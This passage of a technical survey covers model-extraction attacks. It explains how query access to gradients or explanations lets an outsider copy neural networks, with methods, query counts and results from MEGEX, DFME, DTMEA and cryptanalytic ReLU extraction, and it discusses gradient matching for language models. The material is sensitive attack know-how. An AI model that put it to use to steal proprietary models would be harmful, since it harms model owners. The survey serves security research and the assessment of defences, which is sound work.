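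If the service returned the full Jacobian, the ratio would go back to d + 1, but the owner would have to run k backward passes per query. The ratio also assumes that all k outputs are useful, and not all of them were when Jagielski and colleagues copied the ImageNet classifier. With fewer useful outputs the ratio would be higher, although much of the gradient may be just as redundant. Language models need a separate count because they have large vocabularies and discrete inputs.

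### What a gradient costs the owner and the outsider

With backpropagation, the owner can compute a full gradient in roughly two to five times the computing time of one run of the network, however many inputs it has. An outsider who has only outputs needs d + 1 runs, or 785 for the digit model and 150,529 for the ImageNet classifier. A service that priced queries by computing time would therefore charge about as much for a gradient as for a few outputs.

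The outsider's estimate uses finite differences. For input coordinate j, it is

[f(x + s·eⱼ) − f(x)] / s

where s is the size of the step and eⱼ is the direction of the j-th axis. In a ReLU network, the estimate is exact as long as the step doesn't cross a border.

To guarantee this for the network with 784 inputs and 100 neurons, with a 10% chance of failure, Milli and colleagues' bound requires a step of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. Standard 64-bit numbers near 1 are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so adding such a step to an input near 1 would leave it unchanged. The bound covers the worst case, though, and larger steps often work. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) note in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that Jagielski and colleagues had already used finite differences to build a working attack on networks with one hidden layer.

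Rounding makes slopes estimated from small steps unreliable. If a service rounds its outputs to four decimal places, the difference between two outputs can be wrong by 0.0001. With a step of 0.01, the slope can then be wrong by 0.01, which may be as large as the slope itself. A larger step reduces this error, but in a smooth model it also adds more error from the function's curvature.

If the rounding error in the difference is at most η and the second derivative is at most M, the slope error is at most η/s + Ms/2. The best step size is s = √(2η/M), which reduces this bound to √(2ηM). With M = 1, outputs rounded to four decimal places then give an error of up to 0.014, and six decimal places give up to 0.0014, so the outputs have to be 100 times more precise to make the gradient 10 times more accurate.

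Random noise has a similar effect. Suppose each output contains fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, and the outsider uses steps of 0.1. Each estimated slope then has an error of about 0.014. To reduce that to 0.001 by averaging, the outsider would have to make each of the 785 queries about 200 times, or about 157,000 queries in total. An exact gradient would therefore replace far more than d + 1 value queries, which is the ceiling only when outputs are exact. It would replace fewer if the owner also rounded the gradient or added noise to it.

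### Where the count breaks down

Gradient jumps are harder to interpret in deeper networks. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) shows that when one neuron in a deep ReLU network switches on or off, the Jacobian changes by a rank-one matrix, c·rᵀ. Here c describes how the neuron affects each output, and r is the neuron's incoming weights multiplied by the linear map that the earlier layers apply at that input.

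For a neuron in the first hidden layer, r is its weight vector. In later layers, the copier must already know the earlier layers to separate the neuron's weights from the effect of those layers. One jump also doesn't reveal the weights that connect to neurons that are off in the previous layer. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Navigating the Deep* that the earlier layers may also let through too few independent directions for the equations to have a unique solution. The copier then has to combine jumps from several places.

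Gradient access alone doesn't solve this problem. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) tested an extraction method with access to gradients, hidden activations and even the target's parameters. On the largest synthetic network, the method recovered none of the ReLU neurons in the deepest hidden layer. When the network used leaky ReLUs, which let a fraction of negative values through instead of setting them to zero, it recovered 51 to 57 of them. That fits the explanation that switched-off neurons hide information. Milli and colleagues left open whether a network with many layers of h neurons could be learned from a number of gradient queries roughly proportional to its total number of neurons.

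A narrow layer limits how much new information each gradient contains. Every input gradient is a weighted sum of the first layer's weight vectors. One network that Liu and colleagues attacked has 3,072 inputs but only eight neurons in its first layer. Once the copier knows that layer, every further gradient contains eight new numbers, and nine value queries could replace it. But the first layer has about 98% of the network's 25,097 parameters, so gradients could still save many queries while the copier learns that layer. The full Jacobian has a similar limit, because its rank can't exceed the width of the narrowest layer.

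Networks with smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid, have no such borders. Their gradients change gradually from one input to the next, so no jump isolates a single neuron. A gradient still contains d numbers, but Milli and colleagues' algorithm no longer works. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) also excludes smooth activations from its output-only attack.

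Charles Fefferman proved in 1994 that perfect knowledge of the outputs of a sigmoid network, which is smooth, still determines its architecture and weights, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the neurons. Finding them from a limited number of imperfect answers is difficult, but it may be getting easier. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) cites work by Asselineau and colleagues, presented at CRYPTO 2026, on extracting networks "with non-linear activations".

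Low precision can also hide the jumps. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring 16-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.001 apart. If a gradient entry is 1.5 and one neuron contributes 0.0003 to it, the entry may stay the same when the neuron switches off. Abad and colleagues reduce such errors by combining measurements from all the outputs, which works because every row of the change in the Jacobian is a multiple of the same vector r. This takes no more queries, because each answer already includes all the outputs. The improvement was clearest with 32-bit numbers.

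### Convergence rates with noisy derivatives

When answers contain random noise, no finite number of queries determines the function exactly, so statisticians ask how fast the error falls as the amount of data grows. For a general function of d variables with s derivatives, the best achievable squared error from n noisy values shrinks in proportion to n^(−2s/(2s+d)). This rate is very slow when d is large, because the estimate at any point relies on nearby data points, which are scarce in high dimensions.

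*Nonparametric estimation when data on derivatives are available* (Hall and Yatchew, 2007) shows that noisy data on the derivative along one variable can remove that variable from this rate, so the error shrinks as if the function had d − 1 variables. For a function of one variable, this works because g(x) equals g(0) plus the integral of the slope from 0 to x. The noise in the slopes averages out over the whole interval, so the estimate no longer depends only on data near x.

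A full gradient does not, in general, remove all d variables. Hall and Yatchew's method for removing several variables also needs mixed derivatives, such as the rate at which the slope along x₁ changes with x₂. For a function of four variables, they show that all four first derivatives reduce the effective dimension to at most three. Adding all the mixed derivatives reduces it to zero, and the squared error then shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

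The table shows how much more data it would take to make the squared error 100 times smaller, for a function of four variables with s = 3.

| Data | Effective dimension | Increase in data |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 4 | about 2,150-fold |
| Values and first derivatives | 3 | 1,000-fold |
| Values, first derivatives and all mixed derivatives | 0 | 100-fold |

For a function of 784 variables, reducing the dimension from 784 to 783 would barely change the convergence rate. A gradient could still reduce the error by a large constant factor, which the rate doesn't show. Hall and Yatchew also don't account for what it takes to obtain derivatives, and they note that a much larger set of function values without derivatives can give a better estimate.

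One test of the method used simulated data about a firm's average costs, a function of two variables. Derivative data reduced the mean squared error to 38% of an ordinary estimator's with 100 data points, and to 19% with 1,000. The relative benefit grew with the amount of data, unlike on CIFAR-100, where the teacher's answers contained no noise to average out.

*Nonparametric Estimation via Partial Derivatives* (Dai, 2022) obtains better rates by assuming a stronger form of smoothness, which also restricts how the variables interact. With first derivatives along all but one of the variables, the estimation error shrinks at a rate that doesn't depend on d. With the full gradient and at least three variables, it shrinks even faster. The method also allows for biased or correlated errors in the data, which are common when derivatives are estimated from values. But a ReLU network has no second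 derivative at its bends, so it doesn't meet the smoothness conditions these rates require.

### Exact copies from outputs alone

Small ReLU networks can be copied almost exactly from their outputs alone, though gradient queries can save a copier a great deal of work. Carlini and colleagues extracted several such networks this way in 2020. Each network had one output, and the copier knew its architecture, could choose any input and received the raw output at 64-bit precision. The error in the table is the largest difference between the original's output and the copy's over all allowed inputs.

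| Network (inputs–hidden layers–output) | Weights | Queries | Queries per weight | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784–32–1 | 25,120 | 602,000 | 24 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784–128–1 | 100,480 | 2.97 million | 30 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80–40–20–1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 92 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 40–20–10–10–1 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 206 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10–10–10–1 | 210 | 65,500 | 312 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |

For the largest network, Carlini and colleagues' extraction took 30 value queries per weight, compared with a minimum of about one. By the same count, an extraction using gradients would need at least 128 queries in total. Milli and colleagues' algorithm would use about 5,800, roughly 500 times fewer than Carlini and colleagues used. The comparison is rough because the 5,800 comes from a theoretical guarantee and the other figure from an experiment.

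Two 2021 papers prove further results for value queries. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* drops the requirement that the weights be linearly independent. Its algorithm runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size), but the copy is only approximate, with error averaged over random Gaussian inputs. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, by Daniely and Granot, gives exact algorithms for networks with one hidden layer and for many with two, under mild conditions on the weights.

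Deeper networks proved much harder in practice. Carlini and colleagues' method had to try every combination of signs for the neurons in a layer, which is impossible for wide layers. Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed this obstacle, finding all the signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer for a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters. But Liu and colleagues point out that this experiment assumed the copier already knew the weights up to sign. In complete attacks, earlier methods could barely get past the third layer.

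Liu and colleagues ran complete extractions on networks with eight hidden layers of only eight neurons each. They recovered almost all the weights, and the copy's relative error was at most 0.00036 on 73% of the input space. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extended exact extraction to PReLU, another piecewise linear activation.

Some attacks need only the top label. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) reports one on a CIFAR-10 classifier with four hidden layers, although the experiments assumed a perfect copy of all the layers before the one under attack. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) removes that assumption for networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The copies gave the same label as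 the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random Gaussian inputs. These inputs look nothing like the training images, so this figure doesn't measure fidelity on real images.

All these networks are tiny by commercial standards, and most of the attacks depend on 64-bit arithmetic. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) concludes that the polynomial-time attacks don't apply to the larger convolutional networks it studies, which compute with 16-bit numbers. A copier who can't recover the exact weights of such a network can still train a student on its outputs, but only experiments can then show whether gradients help, and by how much.

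## Model extraction experiments that use gradients

A copier whose queries return input gradients can use them in two ways when training a student. It can add them to the loss, so that the student learns to match them, or it can use them to choose the next query, by changing the input in a direction where the teacher's output should be more informative. In the second case, the student may never train on the gradients themselves. Choosing queries also requires more accurate gradients, so smoothing that doesn't harm matching can make the gradients useless for choosing queries.

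### Gradients as training targets

Milli and colleagues tested the first use alongside their theorem for networks with one hidden layer. They trained teachers on 50,000 MNIST images and 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. The copier had a separate pool of 10,000 images without labels, drew images from it at random and sent them to the teacher. The student had the same architecture as the teacher and trained either on the teacher's outputs alone or on outputs and gradients together. With f for the teacher and m for the student, the joint loss was

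‖∇f(x) − ∇m(x)‖² + λ ℓ(f(x), m(x))

where ℓ is the cross-entropy between the two outputs and λ sets how much the outputs count. This is a Sobolev loss with the adjustable weight on the values instead of the slopes. The table shows roughly how many times fewer queries the student needed when it had gradients.

| Teacher and student | Dataset | Saving in queries | Queries with and without gradients |
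|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | MNIST | 1,000-fold | 1 with gradients, to equal the teacher's accuracy |
| Two layers | MNIST | 100-fold | not given |
| Small convolutional network | MNIST | 100-fold | 10 and 1,000, for 95% accuracy |
| Small convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | at least 100-fold | 100 and 10,000 |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | not given, for 75% accuracy |

VGG11 and ResNet-18 are standard image classifiers with 11 and 18 layers. The one-layer network is the ten-class logistic regression discussed earlier, so one query can determine it exactly only if the answer includes the gradients of at least nine of the ten outputs.

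As in the theoretical cases, gradients reduced the number of queries needed but not the amount of data returned. If every answer included all ten gradients, the ten queries to the MNIST convolutional network returned 78,400 derivatives, while the 1,000 queries without gradients returned 10,000 probabilities.

The saving shrank as the networks became more complex. Milli and colleagues conclude that it depends on the network rather than the task, because the small convolutional network gave about the same saving on both datasets. But they report savings only as powers of ten, so the two could still differ by a factor of two or three. The saving probably shrinks because larger networks tend to have smaller linear pieces, so each gradient helps the student with fewer other images.

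The tenfold saving for the larger networks also applies only to fairly poor copies. The threshold was 75% accuracy, while the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in Chan and colleagues' experiments reached 95%. The pool limited both students to 10,000 queries, so the experiment doesn't show whether gradients would still help with many more images. On CIFAR-100, the benefit of Jacobian matching disappeared as the number of images grew.

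Milli and colleagues measured the copy's accuracy against the true labels, not its fidelity to the teacher. If a teacher were right on 90% of images, a copy with 75% accuracy could agree with it on between 65% and 85% of the images. The results therefore show that gradients help a copier build a useful classifier from few queries, but not how closely the copy reproduces the teacher's mistakes.

### Unknown architectures and random inputs

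Someone copying a closed model may not know its architecture. When Milli and colleagues used a two-layer student to copy the one-layer MNIST network, gradients still reduced the number of queries 100-fold. With a one-layer student and a two-layer teacher, the reduction was only tenfold at first. A one-layer network can barely change its slopes from one input to the next, so it can't match a teacher whose slopes do change. Similarly, gradients helped a convolutional student copy the two-layer network much more than they helped a two-layer student copy the convolutional one.

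Milli and colleagues conclude that gradients help more when the student is more complex than the teacher. The larger networks are hard to fit to this pattern because it is unclear which is more complex. A VGG11 student copying ResNet-18 needed about a tenth as many queries with gradients as without, but gradients hardly helped a ResNet-18 student copy VGG11. The student's architecture alone can therefore remove most of the benefit, even when both networks are standard image classifiers and the copier has suitable images.

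A copier may also lack suitable images. To test this, Milli and colleagues replaced the image pool with random Gaussian noise. Gradients then helped even more:

- For the two-layer MNIST network, the saving rose from 100-fold to at least 1,000-fold.
- For the MNIST convolutional network, a student with gradients reached 84% accuracy after 10 queries. Without gradients, it reached 71% after 10,000.
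- For the CIFAR-10 convolutional network, the student reached 50% after 10 queries with gradients, but only 11% after 10,000 without them. Random guessing would give 10%.

A likely reason is that the teacher's outputs are similar for most noise images, so they reveal little about how it separates real ones. Its gradients at those inputs still depend on the weights of every active neuron. But a copy with 50% accuracy isn't a good substitute for most classifiers, and Milli and colleagues note that both kinds of student did much worse on CIFAR-10 with noise than with real images.

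### Smoothed gradients and saliency maps

Services that explain their predictions often process the gradient first to make it easier for people to read. A popular method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise z to the input N times and averages the gradients:

SG(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇f(x + zᵢ)

Milli and colleagues repeated their main experiments with SmoothGrad and found practically no difference from raw gradients. SmoothGrad averages the teacher's gradients over noisy copies of the input, which is equivalent to taking the gradient of the average output. With many samples, the result approaches the gradient of a blurred version of the teacher. If the blurred function resembles the teacher, its gradients are still good training targets, which may explain the finding. The blurring may even remove fine variations that the student couldn't have learned.

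However, the MNIST test used unusually strong noise, 1,000 times the standard deviation of the images, because Milli and colleagues chose the level that gave the clearest pictures. The noisy images contain almost nothing of the original digit, so the result mainly confirms that gradients at random inputs are informative. The CIFAR-10 experiment is a better test of ordinary smoothing because its noise was equal to the standard deviation of the images. They averaged only 10 gradients per query, and they expect much stronger smoothing to eventually make the copied models worse.

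Other kinds of processing discard more information. Many saliency maps show only the absolute size of each slope, scaled so that the largest is 1. For the logistic regression model with weights 2 and −0.5, such a map would be (1, 0.25) at every input. The copier would learn that the first feature matters four times as much as the second, but not that the second lowers the probability. A few value queries could supply the missing signs and scale for this model. For a deep network, the copier can process the student's gradients in the same way and train the student so that its maps match the target's.

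Yan and colleagues did something similar with four explanation methods in an attack called DTMEA. Their student learns two tasks, reproducing the teacher's predictions and its explanations. According to Oksuz and colleagues, adding the explanations raised the student's accuracy by up to the following amounts.

| Dataset | Largest gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.25 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.53 |
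| CIFAR-10 | 9.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.45 |

The gains were larger on the harder datasets, perhaps because copies of MNIST classifiers are already close to perfect. These gains can't be compared directly with Milli and colleagues' results, because a given gain in accuracy at a fixed number of queries may correspond to a large or small saving in queries. A related attack on networks that classify graphs, such as molecules, improved fidelity by 11.59 points on one dataset, but the gains varied with the architecture and explanation method.

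A copier can also estimate explanations from outputs. In XaMEA, another attack by Yan and colleagues, explanations derived from the teacher's predictions kept part of the advantage of real ones. *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample* (2024) estimates gradients for groups of neighbouring pixels, called superpixels, instead of single pixels. The copier changes one superpixel at a time and records how the output changes. With 50 superpixels, this would take 51 queries per image, compared with 3,073 to estimate every slope for a CIFAR image.

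The paper gives two further reasons for not using single pixels. Pixel-level changes can resemble adversarial examples, which some defences try to detect, and raw gradients vary greatly because of particular or redundant neurons. For the latter reason, the paper also removes extreme values from the estimated gradients and rescales them before use. If this makes the gradients more useful to a student, an owner who returns raw gradients is revealing many numbers that contribute little to the student's training.

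### Data-free extraction and MEGEX

Data-free extraction is for copiers who have no suitable images. The copier trains a second network, the generator, which turns random numbers z into an image x = G(z). Training alternates between two steps:

1. The copier sends generated images to the teacher and adjusts the generator to increase the disagreement between teacher and student.
2. The copier generates new images, gets the teacher's outputs and adjusts the student to reduce the disagreement.

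The images don't have to look like anything. They only have to expose differences that the student can learn from. The second step needs nothing but the teacher's outputs, but the first needs to know how the disagreement L changes with the image. By the chain rule,

∇L(x) = (∂ℓ/∂m)·∇m(x) + (∂ℓ/∂f)·∇f(x)

where ∇m and ∇f are the Jacobians of the student and teacher. The copier can calculate everything here except ∇f(x). Output-only attacks estimate the effect of ∇f(x) by sending slightly perturbed images to the teacher.

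Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara introduced MEGEX in 2021 for teachers that return gradient explanations. It uses the returned gradient instead of an estimated one, so the generator receives the same updates it would get if the copier had the teacher's weights. The student still trains on outputs alone, and the copier uses the gradients only to guide which images to query.

On CIFAR-10, the output-only attack DFME produced a copy with 81.13% accuracy after 20 million queries. MEGEX reached the same accuracy after 2.5 million queries, and 91.61% after 20 million. Even 2.5 million queries is 50 for every image in the CIFAR-10 training set. Oksuz and colleagues point out that we can't conclude from such query counts that every service with gradient explanations can be copied with few queries.

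The 81.13% comes from MEGEX's rerun of DFME. The original DFME paper reported 0.92 times the teacher's accuracy with the same number of queries, which would be about 88% for a teacher with 95.54% accuracy. Compared with that result, the saving from gradients would probably be less than eightfold.

The saving is far below the theoretical maximum, a factor of 3,073 for a CIFAR image, because output-only attacks don't measure every slope. They estimate gradients roughly from random directions, since a generator can improve without exact gradients. If they measured every slope before updating the generator, 20 million queries would cover only about 6,500 images. MEGEX also assumes that the service returns the gradients of all ten outputs, or 30,720 numbers, but each generator update needs only one weighted sum of these gradients.

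A copier without access to the teacher's gradient can also choose queries without estimating it. In *Disguide*, the copier trains two students and adjusts the generator to increase the disagreement between them. When the students disagree on an input, at least one of them is likely to be wrong about the teacher. The copier owns both students, so it can compute their exact gradients without querying the teacher. The paper reports improvements in final accuracy of up to 3.42% on CIFAR-10 and 18.48% on CIFAR-100 over earlier data-free attacks. *Disguide* also changes other parts of the training, so the improvement isn't due to the two students alone.

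### When processing ruins the guide

In *MEGEX*, Miura, Shibahara and Yanai (2022) tested whether the attack still works when a service returns processed gradients. They tested SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at noisy copies of the input, with 1, 10 or 25 copies and noise equal to a tenth of the range of pixel values. They also tested Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradients along a straight path from a black image to the input and multiplies the result by the pixel values. Google Cloud's explanation service offered this second method at the time.

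The results differed greatly between datasets:

| Explanation used to train the generator | CIFAR-10, up to 20 million queries | Fashion-MNIST, up to 5 million | SVHN, up to 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | nearly as good as with full access to the teacher | worked | worked |
| SmoothGrad, 25 gradients | about 60% accuracy | worked | worked |
| SmoothGrad, 1 or 10 gradients | about 40% | worked, slightly worse with 1 | worked |
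| Integrated Gradients | about 40% | failed | worked |
| None, generator left untrained | not given | failed | worked |

On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, a student trained on images from an untrained generator did about as well as any other, so using gradients as a guide did not help. On CIFAR-10, estimating gradients from the model's outputs worked better than using SmoothGrad. Miura and colleagues conclude that harder datasets require more accurate gradients, and that making an explanation easier for people to read may also make the model harder to copy.

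SmoothGrad did not harm the student in Milli and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, where the student trained on the gradients directly. The generator may be more sensitive to smoothing because it depends on the difference between the teacher's slope and the student's, which becomes small as the student improves. Suppose the teacher's slope for a pixel is 1.00 and the student's is 0.95, so brightening the pixel increases the disagreement. If smoothing changes the teacher's reported slope to 0.90, the difference becomes −0.05 and the generator darkens the pixel instead. A student that trained on the smoothed slope would learn 0.90 instead of 1.00, which is still a fair approximation. The experiments also differed in images, noise levels and number of queries, so this explanation remains untested.

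The failure with Integrated Gradients is weaker evidence that the method protects a model, because the published formula for recovering the raw gradient omits a step. Miura and colleagues requested explanations for x and for a slightly brighter image, (1 + α)x, and divided the difference by α. With an exact average along the path, this gives the gradient multiplied by the pixel values, so the copier would still have to divide by those values.

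Setting α to 10⁻⁸ causes another problem. The service averages 50 gradients at fixed fractions of the path. If the output is piecewise linear, a change this small almost never moves any of the 50 points onto another piece, so the calculation returns the original explanation. In 32-bit arithmetic, which neural networks usually use, 1 + 10⁻⁸ rounds to 1, so the difference is zero. Miura and colleagues attribute the failure to the small linear pieces of deep networks, and report that the method had worked on networks of up to four layers. Either way, the generator probably never received accurate gradients, so the experiment can't show that Integrated Gradients would withstand a better attack.

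### Perturbing along the teacher's gradient

A copier with real images can also use gradients to decide how to perturb the images. Most random perturbations point in directions that matter little, so *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* uses output diversified sampling instead. For each image, this method draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class, computes the gradient of the weighted sum of the teacher's probabilities with respect to the image, and moves the image a small distance along that gradient.

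A step along a gradient changes the corresponding output much more than a random step of the same length. For a CIFAR image, the typical ratio is the square root of 3,072, or about 55. Because the class weights are random, repeated perturbations of an image also change different combinations of outputs. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* compared gradient-based perturbations with Gaussian noise by measuring the angle between the teacher's and student's Jacobians. Students trained on gradient-based perturbations matched the teacher's Jacobian better, and their training signal was more consistent from one perturbation to the next. Gaussian noise gave no significant improvement over ordinary distillation.

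The effect on test accuracy, shown here in per cent, was smaller.

| Dataset and student size | No perturbation | Gaussian noise | Along the teacher's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.47 million weights | 93.98 | 93.93 | 93.89 |
| CIFAR-100, 36.6 million | 80.51 | 80.39 | 81.88 |
| CIFAR-100, 1.5 million | 75.19 | 74.50 | 76.03 |
| TinyImageNet, 9.2 million | 65.86 | 65.72 | 65.98 |

Gaussian noise never helped. These students had the full training sets, so this fits the earlier calculation that noisy inputs add little when training images are plentiful. Gradient-based perturbations raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.4 points on CIFAR-100 but barely changed it on the other two datasets, though they improved the students' uncertainty estimates on CIFAR-10.

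These gains may come from training the student on images where parts of the teacher disagree, rather than from better Jacobian matching. The teacher was an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, and each part of the student copied one member. The members give nearly identical answers on their training images, so a student that sees only those images can't learn how they differ. The perturbations change the images so that the members disagree. But not all such perturbations helped. Adversarial ones, which aim to make the teacher wrong, lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 93.32%.

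The perturbations worked even when their directions came from a network outside the ensemble. This suggests that a copier could calculate useful directions from their own model and send the teacher only value queries. As with *Disguide*, the teacher's gradient would then be convenient for choosing queries but not necessary. However, the experiment didn't limit queries, so it doesn't measure how many fewer a copier would need with the teacher's gradient.

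### Which experiments make a fair comparison

Oksuz and colleagues' rule, to compare the same attacker with and without the extra signal, can be written as a formula:

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

Here M is the measure of success, A the attacker, o the teacher's outputs, e the explanation, K the background knowledge and Q the number of queries. One can also compare attackers by the number of queries each needs to reach a fixed fidelity.

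Oksuz and colleagues give an example of a misleading comparison from membership inference, where the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. One attack that used explanations did much better than older methods, but so did a version without explanations, because the attack had also introduced a new way of making queries.

Applied to the experiments in this section, the rule gives the following results.

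| Experiment | What the comparison held fixed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Student, image pool and random choice of queries | Passes |
| DTMEA | The two-task design, with and without explanations | Passes |
| MEGEX on CIFAR-10 | Architectures and most training choices | Passes, but the rerun baseline was weak |
| Miura and colleagues | Architectures, datasets and query limits | Passes, except that Integrated Gradients needs two requests per gradient |
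| *Explanation-based data-free model extraction attacks* | Mainly the datasets, since the comparison was with other attacks | Doesn't isolate the explanation |

Milli and colleagues' comparison meets the rule because the gradient term in the loss is the only deliberate difference between the students, but meeting the rule doesn't make the output-only student a strong baseline. With ten queries, 9,990 images in the pool remained unlabelled, and neither student trained on them. A method that also learned from those images might have narrowed the gap.

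*Explanation-based data-free model extraction attacks* describes DMEAE, in which the student also learns to match explanations of generated images. Oksuz and colleagues report that it outperformed DFME and another output-only attack on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. When the teacher's owner perturbed the explanations, the copy's accuracy changed by only 0.49 to 0.65 points. Oksuz and colleagues think the perturbed explanations may still have contained enough structure for extraction. The small change could also mean that the explanations contributed little in the first place. Only running the same attack without explanations could show which is true.

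Queries aren't always comparable. LIME, a common explanation method, runs the model on many variations of an input to produce one explanation, so a single request may involve hundreds of hidden model evaluations. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of requests, the size and precision of each answer and, where possible, the number of times the owner ran the model. They also recommend plotting fidelity against the number of queries, because a single final figure may not show whether explanations saved ten queries or millions.

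The review covers 13 studies of extraction with explanations. Seven use tables of data, five use images and one uses graphs. None concerns a language model. Only two, MEGEX and the study by Milli and colleagues, rely on raw input gradients. Six use counterfactuals, which are nearby inputs that would have received a different prediction. Counterfactuals are related to gradients because, for a linear classifier, the nearest one lies along the weight vector and so gives the gradient's direction. In one of these six studies, a copy of an income classifier reached about 93% fidelity after 1,000 queries.

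People usually copy language models from the text the models produce. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites work that reproduced performance similar to GPT-3.5's with few resources, and later work that reduced the resources needed by choosing better prompts. Neither measured how much input gradients would have helped.

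## Gradient matching for language models and image generators

Researchers have used input gradient matching to compress language models, but only small ones that classify text. The method is harder to apply to text because tokens are discrete and two language models seldom represent a token by the same numbers.

### Gradients between tokens

A language model first looks up each input token's embedding, a row of D numbers in a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The rest of the model is a differentiable function of these embeddings, so backpropagation can compute the gradient of any output with respect to them. For a text of n tokens, this input gradient has nD entries.

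An image classifier's outputs at all inputs determine its derivatives, but a language model's outputs on all possible texts do not, because texts are isolated points in the space of embeddings. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, with embeddings 0 and 1. The functions f(z) = z and f(z) = z² give the same output for both tokens, but at z = 1 their slopes are 1 and 2. A student could therefore match a teacher's outputs on every text and still have the wrong gradients. Some of what a student learns from the teacher's gradients may also have no effect on its outputs for any text.

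The gradient is still useful if it roughly predicts how the output changes when another token replaces the current one. In the example, moving from z = 1 to z = 0 changes the output by −1. The slope of the first function predicts this exactly, while the slope of the second predicts −2.

Embedding coordinates are also arbitrary. If we double every entry in a simple network's embedding table and halve the weights that multiply the embeddings, the outputs stay the same for every text, but the gradients with respect to the embeddings halve. If the student's table has a different width from the teacher's, their gradients have different numbers of entries. Srinivas and Fleuret favoured Jacobians partly because their shape doesn't depend on the architecture, but this advantage disappears when the input is an embedding.

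### Comparing models with different embeddings

The simplest solution is to give both models the same embedding table. *Gradient Knowledge Distillation for Pre-trained Language Models* (Wang, Li and Sun, 2022) copied the teacher's embeddings into the student and froze them during training. This requires access to the teacher's embedding weights and a student of the same width as the teacher.

Jafari, Rezagholizadeh and Ghodsi (2023), in *Improved knowledge distillation by utilizing backward pass knowledge in neural networks*, allow different widths by fitting a matrix Q that converts student embeddings into teacher embeddings. If W_S and W_T are the two tables, with one column per token, the least-squares solution is

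Q = W_T W_Sᵀ (W_S W_Sᵀ)⁻¹

By the chain rule, the transpose Qᵀ would convert a teacher's gradient into the student's coordinates. The conversion is usually approximate. For example, if the student's embeddings have 768 entries and the teacher's have 1,024, then QW_S has rank at most 768, while W_T normally has rank 1,024, in which case the two can't be equal. The method also requires the teacher's embedding table.

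Another approach reduces the gradient for each token to one number, such as the gradient's length. In *AD-KD*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) use attribution scores, which measure how much each token contributed to a prediction. They adapt Integrated Gradients, using a row of padding tokens in place of the black image. For each token, they multiply the gradient, entry by entry, by the difference between the token's embedding and the padding embedding. The length of the resulting vector is the token's score. They then scale the scores across the whole text so that only the tokens' relative importance counts.

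Such scores can be compared between models of different widths, but they depend on the coordinates. Suppose the embedding difference is (1, 1) and the gradient is (3, −3). The products are (3, −3), so the score is the length of that vector, about 4.24. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the difference becomes (1.41, 0) and the gradient (0, −4.24), so the products and the score are zero. The sum of the products is zero in both cases because rotation doesn't change it. Wu and colleagues chose the length because positive and negative entries cancel in a sum.

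That sum is a directional derivative, which measures how fast the output changes as one embedding moves towards another. Suppose a teacher's gradient at the word "good" is (3, −1), and the embedding of "bad" minus that of "good" is (−2, 1). The teacher's directional derivative is 3 × (−2) + (−1) × 1 = −7. A student with three-entry embeddings might have the gradient (2, 0, 1) and the embedding difference (−2, −1, −1), which gives −5. Training can reduce this gap of 2 even though the two gradients belong to different embedding spaces.

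Gradients are also harder to match when the teacher and student use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. If the teacher's tokenizer keeps "unhappiness" as one token and the student's splits it into three, swapping a single token in one model's input doesn't correspond to swapping a single token in the other's. The models' output vocabularies differ too, so even ordinary logit matching needs a conversion. One could add up the signed attributions over each word's tokens and compare the totals, but the teacher and student share a tokenizer in all the language-model experiments below.

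### How many numbers a gradient adds

Take a text of 1,000 tokens and a large model with embeddings and hidden layers 4,096 wide and a vocabulary of 100,000.

| Quantity | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Logits at the last position | 100,000 |
| Logits at all positions | 100 million |
| Independent numbers behind the logits at all positions | 4.1 million |
| One vector-Jacobian product | 4.1 million |
| Jacobian of the last position's logits | 4.1 × 10¹¹ |

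The count in the third row is much smaller than in the second because the model computes the 100,000 logits at each position by multiplying 4,096 hidden values by a fixed matrix. Once a copier knows this matrix, the logits at each position contain at most 4,096 independent numbers. Adding one gradient to the full logits at every position therefore roughly doubles the count. The same matrix limits the Jacobian. At most 4,096 of its 100,000 rows are independent, so about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ numbers remain.

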